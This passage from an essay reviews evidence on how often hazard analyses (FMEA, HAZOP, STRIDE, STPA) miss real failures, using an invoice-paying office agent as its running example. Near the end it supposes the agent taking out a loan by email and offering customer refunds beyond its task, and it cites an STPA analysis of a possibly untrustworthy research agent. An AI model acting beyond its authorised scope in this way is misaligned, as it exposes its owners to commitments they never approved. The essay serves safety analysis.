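| Found by each team | 37.8 | 2.8 | 40.6 |
| Found by both teams | 34.0 | 0.3 | 34.3 |
| Found by neither team | 0.4 | 22.7 | 23.1 |

The two lists would each contain about 41 hazards, with 34 in common, which is very close to what the second auditor saw. The formula would give a total of 48, of which each team had found about 84%. In fact each team has found 58%, and 23 hazards are on neither list. The contractors may have missed far fewer, but their lists would look much the same if they had missed that many. The estimate would not change even if there were 500 hazards that neither team could have found.

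Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with an odds ratio. They multiply the number of hazards on both lists by the number on neither, then divide by the product of the number on only the first and the number on only the second. Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023), in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*, explain that independent lists have an odds ratio of 1. If the ratio is higher, the number of hazards missing from both lists rises in proportion. The ratio is about 20 in the example with 70 hazards. If it were also 20 for the contractors, their single missing hazard would become about 17. They can't calculate the ratio from their lists, because it depends on the number of hazards missing from both, which is what they are trying to find.

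Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee that their lists are independent. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by communication between the people making the lists from dependence caused by the nature of the events, which can arise even if the lists are made separately. If a firm asked the same language model for two lists of hazards in separate conversations, the lists would probably overlap heavily for this second reason. More lists can help, because statisticians can then model some of the dependence. But if the lists are irreparably dependent, no method can recover the total, as *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) makes clear.

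The formula can also overestimate how many hazards are missing. If the IT consultant looked only for attacks and the bookkeeper only for accounting problems, their lists might share one hazard out of fifteen, and the estimate would be far too high. The contractors are less likely to have had this problem, since they used similar methods.

Software researchers have tested capture-recapture where they had a better idea of the true total. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected for defects. One was a 17-page specification for a cash machine with 29 known defects. The researchers made an estimate from every possible combination of two or more inspectors and compared the estimates with the known totals. The median estimate was consistently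 too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. Some of the documents may have had further defects that nobody found, in which case the estimates were even further below the true totals.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. But in *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. The Good-Turing estimate, which software testers apply to random inputs, doesn't need a second team, but it estimates the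 chance that the next input will reveal something new rather than the number of remaining faults.

A small overlap is still useful to a developer. At the mid-point, contractor 1 had listed more than twenty hazards that contractor 2 had not. Some applied only to contractor 1's design, but contractor 2 had good reason to review them. A large overlap between two similar teams is much less reassuring.

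### Fault trees with missing branches

Most firms will have only one list, and will ask its authors or a colleague whether anything is missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, on how well people judge whether a list is complete.

The researchers gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh category for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Their instructions warned them that the remaining branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

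Students who saw the full tree put 8% of failures under "other". One pruned tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have put about 47% under "other", but the average was 14%. The other pruned tree lacked the battery, fuel and other engine problems, which should have raised the figure to 61%, but it reached only 23%. In a second study, students who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

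The researchers then tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Judging by the mechanics who saw the full tree, those who saw it with the starting system, ignition and mischief removed should have put 44% under "other", but they put 22%. Slovic and colleagues consider the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But there were only 29 mechanics in all, and those with the pruned tree still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

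Forgetting may not explain the whole effect. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people did underestimate causes that the tree did not remind them of, but that ambiguous categories also contributed. For example, a student might think of a faulty spark plug but count it under "other engine problems" because the tree no longer has an ignition branch.

Someone who reviews a threat model is in much the same position as the students, and the people who wrote it may be worse off because they chose the branches themselves. Their feeling that the list is complete is therefore weak evidence that it is. It may be worth a little more when people have had regular feedback on similar work. For example, thirty professional software engineers who estimated the number of defects in a document had a median error of zero, though individual estimates could still have been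 much too high or too low. The joinery firm has never run an invoice agent, so it would learn more from having the bookkeeper spend an afternoon writing a separate list than from asking the office manager whether seven items are enough.

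## What hazard analyses missed in process plants and hospitals

Comparing a hazard list with accidents and near misses is a tougher check than asking people whether the list looks complete. Researchers have made this comparison for process plants and hospitals since the 1980s. In most of their studies, the analysis missed between a third and a little under half of what went wrong. But the studies counted different things, and one assessed hypothetical analyses.

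### Sixty-nine incidents in process plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 accounts of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from a databank. From these, they established what had contributed to each event, then decided which contributors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified. The four methods they considered were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes operators could make at each step of a task) and the management oversight and risk tree (a branching checklist that extends to how managers run the plant).

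Suokas and Pyy put the overall validity, the share of contributors that the methods would have identified, at 55%. It was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human ones and only 33% for causes in management and information flow. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. An operator who believes that a full tank is empty, for example, may follow the filling procedure exactly and cause a spill. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management factors mainly in general terms. A tester can't derive a specific test from an entry such as "inadequate training", which fits a great many accidents.

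The assessors already knew how each accident had happened, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that this led them to rate the methods too highly. But the choice of sample also made the methods look less effective than they were, since the plants had presumably dealt with the most obvious hazards already.

With a validity of 55%, the methods could have missed every contributor in fewer than 45% of the accidents. If an accident had three contributors and the methods had an independent 55% chance of identifying each, they would identify at least one 91% of the time, and the plant might prevent the accident by acting on it. The true figure is probably lower, since an analyst who overlooks one maintenance error is likely to overlook others.

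### Real analyses in hospitals

Hospitals offer more direct evidence. Their staff have carried out real FMEAs, and they also report errors and near misses.

Doctors, physicists and technical staff at the University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list 63 ways that planning a form of high-precision radiotherapy could go wrong. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compared the list with 33 near misses that staff had reported over two and a half years. The team had not anticipated 13 of these near misses.

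Yang and colleagues report that the FMEA missed 17% of failure modes (13 of the 76 that appeared in either the FMEA or the reports). But it missed 39% of the near misses (13 of 33). The 17% treats the reports as a second team's list, so it corresponds to a reliability of 83%. The 39% corresponds to a validity of 61%. If the team had added 100 far-fetched failure modes to its list, the 17% would have dropped to 7%, even though the list would have included no more of the near misses. The 39% is therefore the better guide to the chance that the department's next near miss will be missing from the FMEA.

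Three other groups made similar comparisons. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012) studied how an English hospital trust used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that require blood tests during treatment. Gilmore and Rowbottom (*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, 2021) examined lung radiotherapy at a cancer centre in north-west England. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, 2024) made their comparison at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany.

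| Study | Process | Failure modes listed | Events compared | Events not anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of high-precision radiotherapy | 63 | 33 near misses | 13 (39%) |
| Shebl and colleagues | Use of two antibiotics | Separate lists from two teams | 22 incidents | 9 (41%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 36 | 38 incidents | 13 (34%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | Standard external radiotherapy | 23 | 133 reports | 42 (32%) |

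*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites another study in which a hospital's FMEA had not predicted 42% of its reported incidents. The agreement is encouraging, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Seattle result runs from about 25% to 56%.

The teams in Seattle and the English trust had an advantage over the joinery firm because the events had already happened in their own hospitals. All the antibiotic incidents dated from the three years before the FMEA meetings, so some team members may have known about them. The lists still left out the type of failure that staff had reported most often.

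In Erlangen, Kornek and colleagues started with a list of failure modes, which they loaded into a reporting system where staff could select one or describe a new problem. Staff submitted 304 reports in about fifteen months, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis.

The 32% in the table understates how much the Erlangen list missed. Of the 91 reports that matched the list, 68 concerned a single failure mode, in which the outline of an organ that the radiation should spare was missing or wrong. Without those 68, the list missed 42 of 65 reports, or 65%. Staff reported 11 of the listed failure modes, and the analysts derived 16 new ones from the other reports, so 59% of the kinds of failure were new. For a test suite, kinds matter more than reports, since one good test can cover a failure however often it recurs.

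### Failures to act

Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that the English teams had not anticipated were omitted doses. The other two were prescriptions that specified the wrong way for the drug to enter the body. The trust had recruited two teams at separate hospitals, and neither listed omitted doses.

The lung radiotherapy team overlooked similar problems. Six of the 13 incidents it missed were delays, three were problems with appointment times and two were failures to take weekly images. In another, nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Gilmore and Rowbottom say the team had mostly discussed people doing something wrong, rather than failing to act or acting late. They suspect that the scoring encouraged this, because a delay can distress a patient without causing a physical injury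 that a team can easily score. They suggest asking, for each step, what ensures that somebody performs it.

The joinery firm's threat model has the same bias. In all seven items the agent does something it shouldn't, such as paying a thief or disclosing a salary. None describes an invoice the agent overlooks, although an unpaid supplier may stop delivering timber. HAZOP's guide word "none" and STPA's question about commands that a controller fails to give both prompt a team to consider such failures. FMEA's question about how a step could fail is broader, so the hospital teams had to think of them on their own.

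### Where the diagram ends

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops for a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients need regular blood tests to get the dose right. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group listed 72 risks in six hours, including lunch, using a healthcare version of FMEA. The other listed 61 in two hours using the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong.

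Only 17 of the 61 SWIFT risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 risks that it also thought worth analysing further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture, counting partial matches as half, and estimated that there were 190 risks in total, of which the two groups together had found about 110.

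This estimate is rough because the two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the time they had. Nine of the ten participants said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, but the FMEA group's own ratings suggest that not all of them were right.

Both groups also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations of incidents had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The choice and checking of the blood-testing machine and the suitability of the rooms were also largely absent. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment,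 but set it aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Only a narrower item, about whether patients understood a new dose, remained on its list.

Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the task diagram both groups used, which covered only work under the service's direct control. The earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. A more thorough team using the same diagram could easily have missed those risks too. The researchers recommend recording issues that fall outside the scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change.

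A diagram of the invoice agent's work would probably begin with an email and end with a payment. It would not include wages, because paying them is someone else's task. The firm could apply every guide word to every step without noticing that invoices and wages are paid from the same bank account.

### Accidents at chemical plants

Most hospital near misses are minor, whereas investigations in the chemical industry cover major accidents. *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) reviews cases from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. *Results Matter* (MacGregor) summarises an earlier version of this review, which covered 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008 that killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common defect in the hazard analyses was a failure to identify credible causes.

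A review that begins with disasters shows that some of the hazards analyses miss are deadly, but it can't establish how often analyses fail, because it excludes plants where a good analysis prevented a disaster.

Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, analysed a much larger set of 1,000 incidents and judged that a HAZOP was unsatisfactory or absent in 38% of them. The share fell from 60% for the years before 1970 to 27% for 2000–2005. These figures don't measure omissions alone, because they also include incidents at plants that never held a HAZOP, and the technique was not in use for most of the period before 1970.

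In the petroleum industry, the share fell from 40% in the 1970s to 15%, but in the chemical industry it fell only from 45% to 43%. Runaway reactions, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then produces more heat, contributed to 47% of major chemical incidents after 1990. They are much less of a problem in oil refining. A HAZOP team will routinely ask what happens if a vessel gets too hot, but it needs to know the chemistry to answer. Rushton and colleagues described the same difficulty offshore, where a team could consider the right deviation and still not recognise its cause.

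Many incidents also happen when a plant is not running normally. Duguid puts the share at 45%. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads and audits HAZOPs, puts it at 70–80% for major accidents, and reports that over 80% of the analyses it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017), by Tew and Bridges of the same company, estimates that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards in these periods, and that fewer than about 30% of analyses deal with damage such as corrosion and vibration. The company has a commercial interest in more thorough analyses, but even Duguid's lower figure is high for periods that make up a small part of most plants' working lives. Suokas and Pyy had also found maintenance errors among the hardest to identify.

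Some omissions have ordinary causes. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013), based on Feltoe's experience of leading such studies, reports that teams often have too little time and that the design often hasn't been reviewed beforehand, so the HAZOP becomes a design review. Engineers also usually hold a HAZOP before they have detailed drawings or three-dimensional models, so the team can't assess how the equipment will physically fit together. In 2025, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers still listed poor hazard identification and insufficient team involvement among ten common shortcomings.

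### Combinations of ordinary events

Several of the missed failures involved interactions between parts of a system, though none of these studies counted such interactions as a separate category. In Erlangen, the department's main information system and the X-ray system that checks a patient's position kept separate databases. Each could work correctly, but if their labels for a patient's tumours differed, staff might treat one tumour with the plan for another. Another new failure mode arose when doctors set the doses for different targets, then changed the treatment approach without adapting the doses.

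MacGregor found similar gaps by comparing real HAZOPs at oil and gas sites with lists made by a different method. At a heavy oil facility, the HAZOP included no failures that would affect the whole site at once, such as a loss of electricity or of the compressed air that operates instruments. The other method's list also included a control valve failing open while its bypass was also open, a combination that a team can easily overlook when it considers one component at a time.

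The HAZOP listed 58 different causes, compared with 93 for the other method. MacGregor reports this as 63%, but the percentage compares the lengths of the lists, not how far they overlap. In one section it was 115%, because the HAZOP listed more causes than the other method. MacGregor promotes the other method, so the examples are more useful than the totals. Some of the examples favour the HAZOP, whose team raised maintenance problems and awkward equipment locations that only people who worked at the site could have known about.

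### How serious the omissions were

The hospital studies differ on how severe the missed failures were. In Seattle, the 13 failures that the FMEA missed were significantly less severe than those it found, and all ranked in the lower half by overall risk. But *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract of the same study, reports that the hospital's incident system rated three of the 13 as severe or critical. It also places them in the middle half by risk, not the lower half. The four failure modes that Gilmore and Rowbottom added after reading the incident reports scored 2 to 4 out of 10 for severity.

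In Erlangen, Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference in overall risk between the original 23 failure modes and the 16 new ones. Seven of the new ones scored 8 out of 10 for severity. The riskiest could begin with an administrator mistyping a returning patient's date of birth. The search would find no record, and the administrator would create a second one. Doctors might then plan a new course of radiation without knowing about the first. Staff reported this failure seven times, and the hospital had no standard check that would have found the duplicates.

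The results differ partly because the analysts chose different events. The Erlangen analysts considered only reports of errors that caused, or could have caused, unintended exposure to radiation, while the English centre also included delays and appointment problems. Both results can be true if most omissions are trivial but a minority are as dangerous as anything on the list.

Missed failures may also look mild because of how they are scored. Shebl and colleagues found that FMEA teams rated failures as considerably more severe than people who reported similar incidents did. They suggest that the reporters had seen what happened to the patient, while the teams may have imagined the worst. A reviewer who scores a missed failure by its actual outcome will therefore tend to find it mild. The Erlangen analysts avoided this by scoring the worst case for every failure, whatever the actual outcome.

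A severe failure can also have a low overall risk score, so an omitted failure that would have ranked in the lower half could still be disastrous. These teams calculated a risk priority number by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. At the English centre, calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 for severity but 2 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection. Its risk priority number of 40 ranked it 31st out of 36.

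The list had covered five of the six adverse events in the Erlangen reports, the most serious category, but it had missed 14 of the 31 near misses (45%) and 27 of the 96 inconveniences (28%). Six adverse events are too few to show that the list was better at covering actual harm. Of the 17 near misses it covered, 14 involved the same missing or incorrect organ outlines that dominated the reports as a whole.

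### What incident reports miss

The analyses also listed failures that did not appear in any report. In Seattle, this was true of 43 of the 63 failure modes on the FMEA list, and Yang and colleagues note that many of these were potentially severe. In Erlangen, staff did not report 12 of the 23 listed failure modes in fifteen months. The analysts had expected eight of these no more than once a year, so their absence was unsurprising. For the other four, Kornek and colleagues couldn't tell whether the precautions were working or staff were not reporting the failures.

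Staff leave many events unreported. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a reporting system captured about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records, and another in which spontaneous reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. At the English cancer centre, physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports, and doctors submitted none. The comparison may therefore omit failures that doctors noticed, and it can't show whether the hazard list anticipated events that nobody reported.

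Preventing listed hazards also lowers measured validity, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, each of which would cause one incident over ten years if left alone. Analysts list 80 of them, and the plant prevents three quarters of the incidents those 80 would have caused. That leaves 20 incidents from listed hazards and 20 from unlisted ones, so the measured validity is 50%, although the list contained 80% of the hazards. Prevention could have lowered the score in Erlangen, where the list came before the incidents. It can't explain the omitted antibiotic doses, because those incidents happened before the hospitals drew up their lists.

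Practitioners argue that a well-run analysis does much better than these studies suggest. Process Improvement Institute says a HAZOP will find most accident scenarios, and nearly all the major ones, if it has an experienced leader, expert team members, accurate drawings and procedures, and separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The company reports that when its own studies met these conditions, the accidents that later occurred were in the HAZOP report. The claim is hard to refute, since anyone who finds a missing scenario can conclude that one of the conditions was not met. Primatech (2003), another consultancy, says that even with the best efforts, no method can identify every possible accident.

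Process Improvement Institute has also run experiments at several sites in which two equally expert teams analysed the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. The overlap was far greater than between the London workshops, whose participants had never used such methods and had only a few hours, which suggests that skill and time matter a great deal. But because the two teams were so similar, they may also have missed the same scenarios.

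The company advises plants to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance before addressing any other limitation, because it considers the others small in comparison. That may be right for a refinery, but an office agent's failures are likely to be more like the ones the hospital teams missed: omitted doses, late appointments and duplicate records on ordinary working days.

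## Whether a better analysis method closes the gap

Someone who favours tests derived from a threat model can accept every figure from the process plants and hospitals but blame them on poor analysis. If that is right, the joinery firm needs a better method, more time or a second team, and tests written from the improved list will miss very little.

A better analysis method would catch many omissions. It would still miss hazards that lie outside the description of the system, because analysts would have nothing to apply the method to.

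### Threats that STRIDE users overlooked

The best evidence for the reply comes from software security. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year computer science master's students apply STRIDE to a system that newspaper publishers use to produce and sell digital editions. The students came from three years of the same course and worked in 14 teams. The ten teams from the first two years analysed a system with no security controls, and the four from the third year analysed a version with added controls on who could log in and what each user could do.

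The reference list came from STRIDE itself. The standard book on the technique contains 12 "threat trees", which break the six categories down into concrete threats, such as eavesdropping on a data flow. Two of the researchers worked out which of these threats applied to the system. They counted an applicable threat as overlooked if a team's report contained no example of it.

On average, the first ten teams reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. An average of 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but teams found an average of only 36% of the applicable threats (recall). The last four teams averaged 76% precision and 31% recall. The median team found about a quarter of the applicable threats, though one team found 53 of 55 and another found 8 of 60.

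The students had the threat trees in front of them, so these omissions had little to do with imagination. The researchers noticed no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. Teams that spent longer did not find more, although ten teams are too few to rule out a benefit. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

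A more thorough analyst could have found nearly all of these threats, as the best team did, but a thorough analysis takes much longer. The teams had to give only one example of each kind of threat. Applying every threat to every element of the diagram would have produced 214 threats on average. At the students' pace, a single analyst would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest. Microsoft once offered a prototype tool that generated such a list for the user to prune, but its replacement did not.

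A threat missing from the trees could not count as overlooked, so a team could have scored 100% without considering anything beyond STRIDE's own checklist. The teams therefore probably found less than 36% of everything that could go wrong.

Later experiments provide less evidence about omissions. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analysts who examined a diagram element by element with others who examined it interaction by interaction, but did not count overlooked threats. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two techniques in industry. Participants using the "risk-first" technique found twice as many high-priority threats as those using the "risk-last" technique. The risk-last group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. That difference matters to a developer who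 has time to test only the worst threats, even if the two lists are equally long.

Applying STRIDE more patiently would not correct all its weaknesses. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the use of STRIDE on a testbed for power-grid measuring equipment, where it worked well for individual components but could miss threats that arise only from interactions between them.

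### The argument for STPA

Supporters of STPA say it was designed for this problem. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees and other traditional techniques overlook important causes of accidents, such as flawed requirements. A system with flawed requirements can cause harm even when every part works as specified.

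The joinery firm's payday problem is of this kind. An analyst using FMEA would ask how each of the agent's steps could fail, but in this case none of them fails. An analyst using STPA would start with the losses the firm wants to avoid, which might include being unable to pay its staff, and then ask when the command "pay the supplier" could lead to that loss. One answer is the day before payday, though the method doesn't guarantee that the analyst will think of it.

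Some of the reported results from STPA are impressive. Kim's slides, *STPA to Subsea*, describe how two people spent three months applying it to a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Kim also reports that Japan's space agency used STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, plus additional hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

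The missile defence flaws were serious enough to justify a costly delay, so the second analysis was clearly worth doing. But it is hard to tell how much STPA itself contributed, because the London workshops suggest that a second analysis by any method would probably have found something new. A fair comparison would also include systems analysed with STPA first and FMEA second.

A well-known comparison from 2014 has a similar weakness. Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that were missing from an analysis done under ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended practice for safety assessment. The additional hazards mostly concerned software, human factors and operations. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014) is a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. One contributor points out that the older analysis was the worked example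 printed in ARP 4761. Another accepts that industry needs better methods but warns against generalising too far from this case.

### STPA and its rivals on the same system

Experiments in which different people analyse the same system are more informative. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. The groups analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision avoidance system, using a different method for each system. They wrote safety requirements, rules the software must obey to avoid causing harm.

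| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA came first on both measures of completeness, but its lead over FMEA is smaller than it looks. The STPA groups wrote about a third more requirements and took nearly a quarter longer. The shares in the first column also add up to 100%. Either the researchers counted shared requirements more than once, in which case the column only ranks the methods by how many requirements their groups wrote, or no two groups wrote the same requirement, which would suggest that all three groups missed many.

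Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the hazards found with each method in a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher listed 21 hazards using FMEA, and another listed 22 using STPA in about the same time. Half of the STPA hazards had no match on the FMEA list, and eight of the FMEA hazards had no match on the STPA list.

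Those eight included two of the three failures that shared the highest risk priority number, both missing from the STPA list: the system failing to switch from automatic to manual braking, and failing to switch back. The FMEA list also included an attacker's device posing as one of the car's sensors, which the STPA list did not.

The claim that STPA is better at finding interactions received only modest support. Among the hazards that only one method found, only STPA's included interactions between components, but about a quarter of the hazards on both lists were of this type. STPA's causes were more detailed and covered delayed or missing signals more consistently. This helps a tester start a scenario from the cause, which Boeing's simulator trials did not do. Neither list contained a human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, although its first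 function is to warn a driver.

The experiment had only one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person. Other comparisons tend to favour STPA but don't show that it is sufficient. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, which starts from what each function of a system is supposed to do. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) concluded that STPA with a security extension could help analysts identify more hazards than a version of FMEA that includes attacks. It could also take longer, and every method tested had weaknesses.

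The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a study of old and new analysis methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants. The study concluded that no single method could currently handle all the hazards, and suggested combining two established ones. Sandia National Laboratories later built a procedure from parts of STPA and fault tree analysis.

### Longer lists and second teams

All these comparisons score a method by the number of hazards it produces. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (*Ergonomics*, 2022) scored results more strictly, using signal detection theory to compare them with a reference and count false alarms as well as hits and misses. Participants applied STPA or one of two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, on two occasions.

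STPA produced the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity. The consistency between a participant's first and second attempts was also only weak to moderate. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the methods. This is a reason not to treat STPA's longer lists as more accurate, though it does not prove that the methods are equally good.

Adding a second team may help more than adopting a new method. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared individual participants' Net-HARMS analyses with one prepared by two experts. The individuals did poorly, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. Pooling would probably have helped the STRIDE students too, because different teams seem to have missed different threats. If each team had an independent 36% chance of finding any given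 threat, two teams would find 59% of the threats between them and four would find 83%.

Pooling works less well for hazards that everyone finds hard to identify. For example, both English antibiotic teams did not list omitted doses. Experts who prepare a reference analysis can miss the same hazards as the participants, and the pooled list would then score well against that analysis but still be incomplete.

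### Hazard lists for AI systems

In 2025, Mylius found that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. To show what STPA could add, Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for a research agent that works inside an AI company and may not be trustworthy. The analysis identified technical causes of hazards and organisational ones, such as commercial pressure that could delay a decision to shut the agent down.

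Mylius did not score the analysis against incidents or another team's list. The analysis found some causes that the safety case sketch didn't mention, but the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also took all 18 hazards from an existing threat model and traced the causes of only one. The demonstration therefore gives some reason to think that STPA can find missing causes of a hazard somebody has already listed. A company could test whether STPA also finds missing hazards by running the pilot that Mylius recommends, comparing the results with those of its current methods and recording the cost.

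Mylius expects language models to do more of this work, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that uses language models this way, and they report high accuracy. They validated it on STPA analyses that engineers and researchers had already written. Agreement with those analyses shows that a model can save engineers time, but not that it would find hazards the engineers missed, because those hazards aren't in the analyses used to check it.

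*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a form of STPA-based hazard analysis in which language models check their own work. These checks can reveal a contradiction or a command that nobody considered, but they are no better evidence of completeness than a second list from the same model.

A more demanding test would use a model whose training data ended before a set of known incidents. Researchers would give it the system description from that time and measure the validity of its list against the later incidents.

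Language models could still be very useful for the kind of omissions seen in the STRIDE experiment. A program can pair every element of a diagram with every threat in the trees, so that none is left out because an analyst got tired, and a model can then judge which of the 214 pairings deserve attention.

### What the description leaves out

Every method discussed here works from a description of the system, such as the task diagram that limited both London workshops. The STRIDE students had about 50 pages of documentation and drew correct diagrams, so they could have found the threats they missed from the material they had. The joinery firm has no such documentation, and its diagram could be out of date in several ways.

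The diagram might lack a connection. Suppose that years ago the office manager set the accounts mailbox to forward anything with "statement" in the subject line to an outside accountant, who has since retired. If the agent asks the bank to email its statements, the accountant will receive them too. An analyst could apply every guide word to every arrow on the diagram and still miss this, because the diagram has no arrow for the forwarding rule.

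The model might also gain a new ability. When the account was empty, the old model reported that the payment had failed. Its more capable replacement finds a lender's advertisement in the mailbox and arranges a loan by email. The diagram is still correct, since the agent could always send email, but the firm never considered what a better model might do by email.

Or people might start using the agent for something else. The owner, pleased with how it handles invoices, starts forwarding customers' complaints to it, and the agent offers refunds. The firm's threat model covers paying suppliers but not dealing with customers.

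The loan illustrates why unsafe commands are harder to specify for agents than for most machines. In a chemical plant, the command "open the valve" has a limited number of effects, so asking when it would be unsafe leads to fairly specific answers. An agent's command to "send an email" can have almost any effect that words can have. An STPA user could write "the agent sends an email that causes harm" and claim to have covered the loan, but that entry would help a tester no more than "the agent acts recklessly".

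STPA helps analysts draw a wider diagram. They can include the owner, the bank and the model's supplier, and ask what each wrongly believes about the others. Partly for such reasons, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, argue that HAZOP and FMEA "do not guarantee completeness" and that only a system approach can provide it for plant, people and procedures. But somebody still has to decide where the system ends. Mylius placed the internet outside the boundary, and all six losses in the example fall on the AI company, though Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses. An analysis limited to those six would count a break-in at another organisation, such as the one at Hugging Face, only indirectly, as damage to the company's reputation or legal position.

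Assumptions can also narrow the search for threats. One of the STRIDE teams ruled out some denial-of-service threats by assuming that the publisher's data store had unlimited capacity. The team wrote this assumption down, so a reviewer could challenge it. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) observe in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts in practice leave their assumptions implicit. If nobody at the joinery firm writes down the assumption that the agent will never borrow money, nobody will think to reconsider it when the model changes.

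### Which omissions more effort would remove

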